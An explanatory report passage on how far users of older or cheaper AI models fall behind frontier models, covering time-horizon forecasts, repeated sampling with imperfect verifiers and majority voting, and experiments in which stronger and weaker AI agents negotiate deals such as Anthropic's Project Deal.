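Even if the ratio between two models' horizons stays fixed, the absolute difference grows as both increase exponentially. Suppose an insider's model has a 10-hour horizon and an outsider's model, six months behind, has a horizon of about 3.5 hours. If horizons double every four months, they will be 80 hours and about 28 hours a year later. A job that takes a skilled person 40 hours is beyond both models at first, but after a year only the insider can expect to get it done.

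The ratio also grows if progress is faster than exponential. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models one way this could happen. Once AI has automated AI research, better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI sooner. Computing power for experiments stays fixed in the model, so the acceleration comes entirely from software.

When growth accelerates, a constant lag can produce a rapidly widening gap in capability. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months left before the leader's growth would become infinite, although real growth would hit some limit first. The leader's capability is then (m + 3)/m times that of somebody three months behind. This ratio is 1.25 with a year to go, 2 with three months to go and 4 with one month to go.

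Nardo's uplift figures come from the AI Futures model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. The full set includes a third date and a six-month lag:

| Date in the forecast | Newest model | Three months old | Six months old | Insider's advantage over a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | About 2x | About 1.5x | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 25 |
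| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 189 |

In February 2029, a developer with the newest model would do 84 days' worth of research in a day. An outsider with a three-month-old model would do nine days' worth, and an outsider with a six-month-old one would do just over three. Nardo marks the older models' figures for June 2028 as uncertain.

The whole table is a forecast, and it depends heavily on how fast time horizons grow. The AI Futures model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. Its own model reaches near-total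 automation of AI research around 2032 and does not cover what happens after that, so METR's disagreement is more with the table's dates than with the size of the later jumps.

Those jumps depend on a strong feedback loop, for which there is only limited evidence so far. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says its progress in pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026, but credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The AI Futures Project later updated its model to account for the training needed to apply software improvements. This made very fast progress less likely, which should also make multiples as large as those for May 2029 less likely.

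The AI Futures Project also says its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. A pause, new regulation or a chip shortage would slow the growth. Nardo also assumes that outsiders stay three or six months behind throughout, although the post expects delays to lengthen as governments become more involved in release decisions. If the lag lengthened, outsiders would fall further behind than the table shows.

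The table therefore helps explain why a three-month lag might not stay tolerable, since that argument depends only on accelerating progress. It is much less useful as a prediction for 2029, because its numbers depend on all of these assumptions.

### Estimates for each tier

The gap is hardest to estimate for free users, because companies give away different models. Epoch's scores for the smaller models of early 2026 allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February, scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro had three months earlier. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March, scored lower than GPT-5 had seven months earlier. The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with these differences, and neither model represents every free plan.

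The table converts lags into task-length ratios using a four-month doubling time. It leaves out the effect of filters, which can put a customer much further behind on particular requests.

| Who is behind whom | Estimated lag | Ratio of task lengths | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations behind developer staff | About 6 weeks | 1.3 | Weak: one model, Mythos Preview |
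| Paying customers behind developer staff | 3 to 6 months | 1.7 to 2.8 | Weak: a guess that fits the dates for Mythos, and says nothing about models that never go on sale |
| Paying customers behind vetted organisations | None to 2 months | 1 to 1.4 | Dates are firm, but cover only a few releases in 2026 |
| Free users behind paying customers | 3 to 7 months | 1.7 to 3.4 | Weak: inferred from the index scores of two small models |
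| Open-weight users behind paying customers | 4 to 6 months on Epoch AI's index, 8 to 10 on private benchmarks | 2 to 5.7 | Fairly firm for spring 2026, less so after the summer's open releases |
| EU and UK customers behind US customers | None for public releases in January to May 2026 | 1 | Firm for that period, before the June suspension |

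## Whether more compute can make up for a weaker model

Someone whose best model is months behind the frontier may still be able to spend more on running it. Whether that makes up the difference on a given task depends on how much extra inference compute (computation used to run a trained model) the weaker model needs to match one answer from the stronger model. Sometimes no amount is enough, either because the weaker model never produces a right answer or because its user can't tell which of its answers is right.

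*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to spend the compute. A model can reason for longer before giving a single answer. It can answer the same question many times and pick one answer by a vote or a check. Or it can search, scoring unfinished answers and continuing only the promising ones. Repeated answering is the easiest of the three to analyse, and anyone can do it with any model.

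### Repeated tries with a perfect verifier

A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an answer is right. Suppose it is perfect, so it accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

probability of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the weaker model succeeds on each try with probability p, it needs k = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) tries to have a 50% chance of at least one success, or about 0.69/p when p is small. The table compares the cost of those tries with the cost of one try by a stronger model that succeeds half of the time and costs ten times as much per try.

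| Weaker model's success rate per try | Tries needed to reach 50% | Cost relative to one try by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 69 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 69 |
| 0 | Never reaches it | No finite budget is enough |

Repeated tries cost less if the user stops at the first success. With a 5% success rate per try and a limit of 14 tries, a user will make about ten on average with the weaker model, which together cost roughly as much as one try with the stronger model.

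The owner of the stronger model can also try again, though. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. The weaker model therefore costs less per success only if its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. If it costs a tenth as much per try, it has to succeed more than a tenth as often. When the stronger model succeeds 50% of the time, a weaker model that succeeds 5% of the time costs the same per success, and one that succeeds 1% of the time costs five times as much.

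These calculations need the success rate on the particular task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. A model that averages 5% might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 14 tries would solve about half of them. Or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others, so extra tries wouldn't help. Real sets of tasks fall in between, so repeated tries help less than the formula predicts from the average.

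It is also hard to know when to give up. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with either a success rate of zero or one of about 3%, which would make another hundred tries worthwhile.

### Early evidence for compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI players for the board game Hex and found that more compute during play could make up for less compute during training. A player trained with ten times as much compute needed roughly one-fifteenth as much during play to play equally well. Games are a favourable case because a program can explore many sequences of moves and the rules determine who has won.

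In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested language models by generating up to 10,000 answers to each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed the data in *When More Sampling Hurts*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved 27% with one try and reached 98% coverage with 10,000. The larger model, with nearly nine times as many parameters, solved 48% with one try. With a perfect verifier, which always picks out a right answer if there is one, the smaller model would have solved about twice as many problems in 10,000 tries as the larger model did in one.

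Charlie Snell and colleagues reached a more limited conclusion the same year. They found that a smaller model could match a much larger one on problems the smaller model already solved some of the time, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). This means p must be above zero, and in practice well above it.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that more compute can make up for a weaker model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N calculations per token, so a 1-billion-parameter model can write 70 tokens with the computation a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. The researchers fitted formulas to results from 106 small models to work out how a developer should divide its budget between training and repeated tries. The best choice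 was a much smaller model than usual, trained on much more text and then sampled many times.

However, all of these models had under a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. A problem also counted as solved if any try was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. The result applies to a developer that has yet to train its model, since a customer who already has a weaker model cannot choose how much text its developer trained it on.

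High coverage can also overstate what a model can do. *Keep Guessing?* (Honovich and Levy, 2025) compared repeated sampling with listing plausible answers. On MATH and a set of factual questions, the list did about as well or better with far fewer guesses. Some of the smaller Llama model's 98% may therefore come from 10,000 tries covering most of the plausible answers, whether or not the model can solve the problem.

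### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong answer with probability f. Each try then produces an accepted right answer with probability p or an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the model tries again. The chance that the first accepted answer is right is:

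p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of tries. More tries make it more likely that the model eventually produces an answer the verifier accepts, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right.

| Success rate per try | Verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 91% |
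| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if the verifier accepts wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones. A verifier that is good enough for a strong model can therefore be almost useless for a weak one. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, 95% of the accepted answers from the strong model in the top row are right, compared with only 17% for the model in the third row.

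Compute can still help if the user uses it to check answers. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong answers and err independently, only 0.25% of wrong answers will pass both. That would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%. But running the same tests twice adds nothing, and two different sets of tests may miss the same unusual input.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They used two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which have a short set of tests for each task and extended versions with many more. The short set served as the verifier, and the extended set showed which accepted programs were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

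The weaker a model was, the more often the programs that passed the short tests were wrong. For several models, these programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so the models could not have caught up with GPT-4o however many tries they had.

One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the short tests, which contained only whole numbers, so a person using those tests would have accepted it, but it failed the extended tests.

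Stroebl and colleagues also report measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks were easy for it, with a success rate of 87%, and on the rest it succeeded 13% of the time. The tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. With these figures, the formula gives an accepted program a 96% chance of being right on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones. Even unlimited tries would raise the model's overall accuracy only from about 56% to 72%.

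The same figures show why a user should sometimes stop trying. The model usually produces an accepted program for an easy task within a few tries, so the tasks still without one are mostly hard. On those, the next try has a 13% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that is accepted. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a working program does good, another try does more harm than good on average.

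In their experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten, even when computation was free. When the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a working program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. But some models, including the Code Llama family, could benefit from many more tries when the penalty was low, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed so much.

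The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were short, so the numbers will not hold for a current model working on a large codebase. The formula still applies to any model with an imperfect verifier.

### Majority voting

Without a verifier, a user can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. The argument for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters make mistakes independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% with 101.

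Correlated errors weaken this effect. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, N votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. This seriously limits a panel of different models that learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

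Bay and Yearick give a better explanation of why sampling many answers from one model has a limit. Each try is an independent draw from the same distribution of answers. When they compared five separate runs of a small model, its success rate on a given problem hardly varied. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over thousands of tries will almost always be wrong.

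A large vote can also be right when most of the individual answers are wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost always win. Voting accuracy therefore settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. After that, more votes only make the result more consistent.

Bay and Yearick measured this limit by having a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answer each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single try was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first 64 tries. But the right answer appeared somewhere among the 256 tries for 88% of the problems.

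In Brown's data, the smaller Llama 3 model reached 87% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by voting over as many as 10,000 tries. The larger model got 93% with one try. The smaller model would have reached 100% with a perfect verifier, so it lacked a way to pick out its right answers.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested voting across repeated tries in AIMO 3, a mathematics contest for AI systems with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants had five hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With eight tries per problem, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 points over 21 runs, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the answers did not reliably improve the larger model's score.

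Giving the smaller model 32 tries lowered its score to 26. The time limit was the same, so each try got less time and the success rate per try fell from 61% to 52%. The experiment tested how to divide a fixed budget, so it provides little evidence about how much a larger budget would help. Also, only one run used 32 tries.

In the same contest, voting missed some right answers that the model had produced. The best voted run of gpt-oss-120b scored 42, but the organisers found that 20 tries included a right answer on about 45.5 problems, and 100 tries on about 49. Nitarach accepts that a good verifier could recover some of this difference, and that the negative result covers changes to prompts and sampling, not better ways of choosing an answer.

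Nitarach's correlation measurements do not support the conclusion that more varied prompts had nothing left to improve. The paper reports that errors on repeated tries were negatively correlated in all 19 cases measured, but the formula used always gives −1/(N − 1) for N tries, however the votes fall, so the values contain no information about correlation. The contest results are better evidence that varied prompts did not help, since an equal mix of four strategies scored 38, slightly below the average for the standard prompt.

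### Cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

The best recent comparison in dollars is by Yang and colleagues, who gave five low-priced models extra compute and compared them with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The 350 tasks covered mathematics, programming, office workflows across several apps, and command-line work. The low-priced models could use two or four times the token allowance of one attempt, and the cost included any calls to a model that judged the answers.

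The table shows the most accurate result among the cheap models in each field. All four came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Field | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Cost per task | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its best | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60 | $0.103 | 52 of 60, choosing from three answers | $0.176 |
| Programming | 99 of 100 | $0.028 | 99 of 100, one attempt | $0.013 |
| Office workflows | 148 of 160 | $0.097 | 82 of 160, choosing between two plans | $0.020 |
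| Command line | 13 of 30 | $1.93 | 3 of 30, one attempt | $0.307 |

Opus first scored 93 in programming because the test computer lacked a standard software library, and the same programs scored 99 once it was installed. Flash matched that score with one attempt at less than half the cost, so it didn't need extra compute to catch up.

In mathematics, extra compute raised Flash's score from 46 to 52, but Flash then cost more than Opus and was still less accurate. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that rate, Flash with three answers cost $0.088 per problem, slightly less than Opus, but scored somewhat lower.

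Flash's price per output token is about a seventeenth of Opus's, but one attempt at a mathematics problem by Flash cost half as much as one by Opus, so Flash must have written roughly eight times as many tokens. A customer who compared only token prices would expect about 17 Flash attempts for the price of one Opus attempt, but would get two.

How a system chose among its answers made a large difference in programming. Each of the five models wrote three programs per task, giving 500 sets of three, and 457 of those sets contained a correct program. When the model judged its own programs, it submitted a correct one in 376 cases, partly because it often failed to return a choice. Another method ran the programs on the examples that came with each task and submitted the one that passed the most. It gave 453 correct submissions and cost less.

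Simple tests worked much better here than Stroebl and colleagues found. The tasks and models differ, and picking the best of three programs is safer than generating more until one passes, because a weak program has few chances to pass by luck in three tries.

Extra compute helped least on tasks in which a model takes actions. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot always undo it and try again, so the researchers had the models compare plans before carrying one out. This raised Flash's score on workflows from 78 to 82. Having Flash review its own work after every two steps lowered the score to 55.

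The results for agents are weak evidence about planning, because many attempts by the other models broke down before carrying out any plan. For MiniMax M2.5, this happened in 159 of 160 workflows. Each attempt also had at most four times the normal allowance, so the experiment cannot show what a hundred or a thousand times the normal allowance would achieve.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

A large budget helps most with formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts essentially no wrong proofs, provided the user has stated the right theorem. A person with a weaker model can therefore leave it running and trust whatever passes, at the average cost of c/p derived above. But if the weaker model is a thousandth as likely as the stronger one to find a proof on each try, it needs a thousand times as many tries on average. For the hardest theorems, the chance may be so small that nobody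 could pay for enough tries.

Checking each step as the model works can greatly reduce the compute a weaker model needs. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the weaker model gets each one right 90% of the time and the stronger model 99%. If the user can check only the finished work, the weaker model succeeds on 0.5% of its attempts and the stronger one on 61%, so the weaker model needs about 194 attempts on average for each success. If the user can check every step and repeat only the ones that fail, the weaker model needs an average of about 56 steps, compared with 50 if it made no mistakes.

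Proof checkers and compilers do some of this step-by-step checking, which is why search over unfinished answers works well with them. But they don't check whether a valid step in a proof helps complete it.

Ordinary programming is less favourable, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Someone with a weaker model and a large budget should probably spend part of it on better tests before generating more programs. Having the weaker model write the tests is risky, because it may overlook the same cases in the tests as in the programs. Stroebl and colleagues studied only tests written by people, and suggest that tests written by models could put weaker models further behind.

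Attacks on software are often easy to check too, because an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program. Keeping the best models away from attackers therefore gives less protection against those with a weaker model and plenty of money. It is harder for a defender to show that a program has no serious flaws, because no single test can establish that.

### Tasks that are expensive to check

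For advice, strategy and negotiation, checking is usually the main expense. If a check costs v and catches every mistake, the average cost of a success becomes:

(c + v) / p

Suppose a weaker model costs $1 per try and succeeds 5% of the time, while a stronger one costs $10 per try and succeeds 50% of the time. If checking answers is free, each success costs an average of $20 with either model. If an expert charges $50 to read each answer, the average rises to $1,020 with the weaker model and $120 with the stronger one. The weaker model's low price then hardly matters, because most of the money goes to reading bad answers.

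Other ways of choosing an answer are less reliable. Voting requires answers that match, and two business strategies never match word for word. A second model can score the answers, but Hariri and colleagues note that model judges are biased by the order and length of the answers. The more answers the judge scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one exploits a flaw in the judge. Even in mathematics, a model can fail to select its own right answer. Qwen3-Next, one of the five cheap models, produced at least one right answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a right answer to only 30.

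Sometimes checking is impossible until it is too late. A company may not learn for years whether its strategy was good, and it won't see how the alternatives would have turned out. A negotiator usually gets one chance with a given opponent and cannot take back an offer. A user can rehearse with a simulated opponent, but how much that helps depends on how accurate the simulation is.

These experiments cover mathematics, programming and computer tasks, so applying their results to advice or negotiation is an inference. It relies on the verifier formula, which applies to any subject, and on the assumption that people judge such answers poorly, though experts may judge them quite well. If a model gives good advice 20% of the time, an expert who accepts 5% of bad advice ends up with good advice 83% of the time, while a novice who accepts half of the bad advice does so only 33% of the time. The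 novice therefore needs the stronger model more than the expert does.

A user with a large budget can still have the model reason for longer, collect more information, or separate out the parts that are easy to check, such as the arithmetic in a business plan or the citations in a legal memo. That leaves fewer questions for human judgment, though the quality of the advice often depends on them.

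## What happens when a stronger agent meets a weaker one

The result of a negotiation between AI agents depends on both sides' models. This has begun to matter outside the laboratory because some people and companies now let agents bargain for them. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times columnist describes how Meta's consumer agent, Muse, offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill.

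A better agent can help its user in three ways. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale then creates a $40 gain for them to divide. A better agent may find a sale that a worse one would miss, or improve its terms, which increases the total gain and can leave both sides better off. It may also get its user a larger share of the gain, in which case every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. Finally, it may avoid an error, such as paying $90 for the bicycle.

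### Project Deal

The experiment closest to a real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026. In the company's San Francisco office, 69 employees volunteered to let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic adjusted for their purchases and sales and paid out afterwards as a gift card. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about their goods, prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

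Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know how the markets differed, or which one was real, until they had answered a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody lost money by having Haiku.

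| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, sold once by each model | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
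| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the effects on the chance of a sale and on satisfaction were not significant.

The other effects were large for such a small market. People in the real market took part in about 5.4 deals each, so two more is a big increase. The price differences of $2.45 and $2.68 were each about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

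Haiku was assigned at random, so the results are good evidence that Opus did better for these volunteers. The price estimates are somewhat weaker evidence than the count of deals because they include only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities in the first place.

It is harder to know how far the result applies to other people. The participants were AI company staff who volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues. One told Claude he wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler". Strangers negotiating over a car would probably bargain harder, which could widen the gap between the agents. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the better one earns its user more, although it published its full statistical results.

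In Project Deal, people's instructions to their agents made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for that, the effect was no longer significant, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Other research suggests that instructions do matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that when Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them, outcomes varied more than when people negotiated themselves. All the agents used the same model, so the model cannot explain the variation. Project Deal had only 69 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect of prompting.

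### A larger total gain

Opus agents closed more deals than Haiku agents, but some of those deals may have replaced ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Project Deal therefore doesn't show that better agents increased the total gain.

To measure the total directly, Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a shop. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the shop can sell it for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment.

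The order quantity determines the total profit, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. When demand averages 80 units, an order of 80 gives a total expected profit of about $2,160. An order of 60 lowers that to about $1,795, because the shop will usually run out.

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the top models captured 98.9% of the possible profit, while the weakest group, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, captured 91.0%. But the top models took more rounds. Once Liang and Xu subtracted a cost for each round, both groups captured about 65%, so better agents produced a larger total only when delay cost little.

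In principle, someone with a weak agent could gain from meeting a strong one by getting a smaller share of a larger total. On these figures, a rise in the total from 91.0% to 98.9% would offset a fall in that person's share from 50% to 46%. Most of the differences in share that researchers have measured are larger than that.

### A larger share

Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, with the smaller GPT-5-mini to see how capability affects the split of profit. The total profit hardly changed, so one side's gain was close to the other side's loss. The table shows the buyer's share.

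| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The buyer's share rises from 35.2% when GPT-5-mini buys from GPT-5.2 to 52.3% when the models swap roles, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The swap changes both agents, so a person who upgrades only their own agent gains less. A buyer who moves from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 10.4 points against a GPT-5-mini seller but only 2.7 against a GPT-5.2 seller. A seller who makes the same upgrade gains 6.7 points against a GPT-5-mini buyer and 14.4 against a GPT-5.2 buyer, so the seller's model mattered more on average.

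*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry with nine earlier models, which haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

Zhu and colleagues measured losses on 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Buyers who instead had one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers who had one got 7% to 14% less. The researchers describe the sellers as earning less, but the figures measure the fall in average sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If an item's cost is 70% of its usual price, selling it for 14% less removes almost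 half of the profit.

These models are now old. The weakest, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022, and the newest came out in spring 2025. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property deals must largely determine the percentages. The study is better evidence that unequal agents produce unequal deals than of how much anyone would lose today.

### Patience and bargaining style

Liang and Xu conclude that patience affects the split more than capability does. They told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% of the value with every round of delay, and one with 0.4 loses 60%. An impatient agent has more reason to accept a poor offer because it loses more by waiting for a better one.

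When each model negotiated against a copy of itself, the experiment's factors together explained only about 15% of the variance in the buyer's share, and differences in patience accounted for 90% of that explained variance. Neither side had the better agent in these negotiations, so the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini allow a fairer comparison of patience and capability. In those pairings, patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 points, from 26% to 67%, while capability moved it by 17 points.

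If this held in real markets, anyone could compensate for a weaker model for free by telling it to be patient. But each agent in the experiment was told the other side's patience as a fact. A real opponent would have no reason to believe such a claim, since everyone could make it. More patience also isn't always better. When the buyer lost little by waiting, five of the nine models got better results on average if their prompt made them less patient than the buyer really was.

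A model's bargaining style can also outweigh its general capability. Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model in the study, captured 98.7% of the possible profit when it negotiated with itself. But it kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. As sellers to other companies' flagships, GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Qwen3-Max tended to add a small margin to its costs, while Gemini opened by claiming most of the profit.

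The larger of two models from the same company usually bargains better. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found this trend among Gemini models, but no broad trend across companies. Project Deal could not have compared companies, because both of its models came from Anthropic.

Two papers from December 2025 also found that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it bargains. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) had six models play three bargaining games. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 mini did much worse in the games. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles.

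Even the stronger models were easy to anchor, meaning that the first offer strongly influenced the final price. When Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated with itself, the correlation between first offer and final price was 0.91. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that were told what the other side wanted. They understood the information but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and opening offers still largely determined the result. An agent that makes a bold first offer may therefore get a better deal than one that reasons better.

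Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is weak because they tested four small OpenAI models, each against a copy of itself, so no strong agent met a weak one. Their comparison with people is more useful. In a house sale where the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, people typically settled at $230,000. Two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. The models also mostly ignored changes in leverage, such as one side having a better alternative or less time.

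### Outright errors

Weaker models also agree to deals that their users have told them to reject. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the top ones. Nearly all of these contracts involved two models that cannot reason before they answer. GPT-4o-mini, the worst of them, accepted a loss-making contract in more than a third of its negotiations.

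Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, against 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was only loosely linked to bargaining skill, since GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, in 0.4% of cases. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price. Some test budgets were too low for any sensible deal, so overspending might be rarer in ordinary shopping.

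Other mistakes cost users money without breaking a rule. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget early, and sellers then raised their price to match it, sometimes above the list price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller.

Ordinary software can prevent the worst of these errors without a stronger model. It can compare each contract with the user's limit and block any that exceed it, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. This check would not stop an agent from giving away information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a person with institutions such as insurers, landlords and hospital billing offices. In 47% of its cases, the user forbids the agent to mention a particular sensitive fact that would be tempting to use.

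Newer agents still make mistakes. When Visa had AI agents shop for products such as televisions and laptops, they failed nearly half of the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*).

### Why losers may not notice

Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

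The fairness ratings are better evidence that people didn't notice a difference than the ranking is. Only 28 people ranked the models, so at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. Even if two thirds of all such users preferred it, a test this small would miss the preference more often than not. Some participants may therefore have noticed a difference that the survey didn't detect.

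However, the survey showed people their results from all four markets, while a real customer never sees what a better agent would have achieved. Someone who pays $65 for a bicycle does not know that a better agent could have bought it for $55. Deals that an agent fails to find are even harder to notice, because they leave no record.

Prices also vary too much for individuals to learn from experience. Given the spread in Anthropic's data, a seller would need to have each agent sell the same 50 or so items once to have an 80% chance of detecting the $3.64 difference. Households don't sell the same 50 items twice, but a company that negotiates thousands of contracts can run this kind of test on its own agents, so it is much more likely to discover that one is weak.

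An agent can also lose its user money before any bargaining starts. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that McGill University researchers tested eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and faced an artificial cost for looking up product details. If an agent never looks up a cheaper product, its user may never learn that the product exists.

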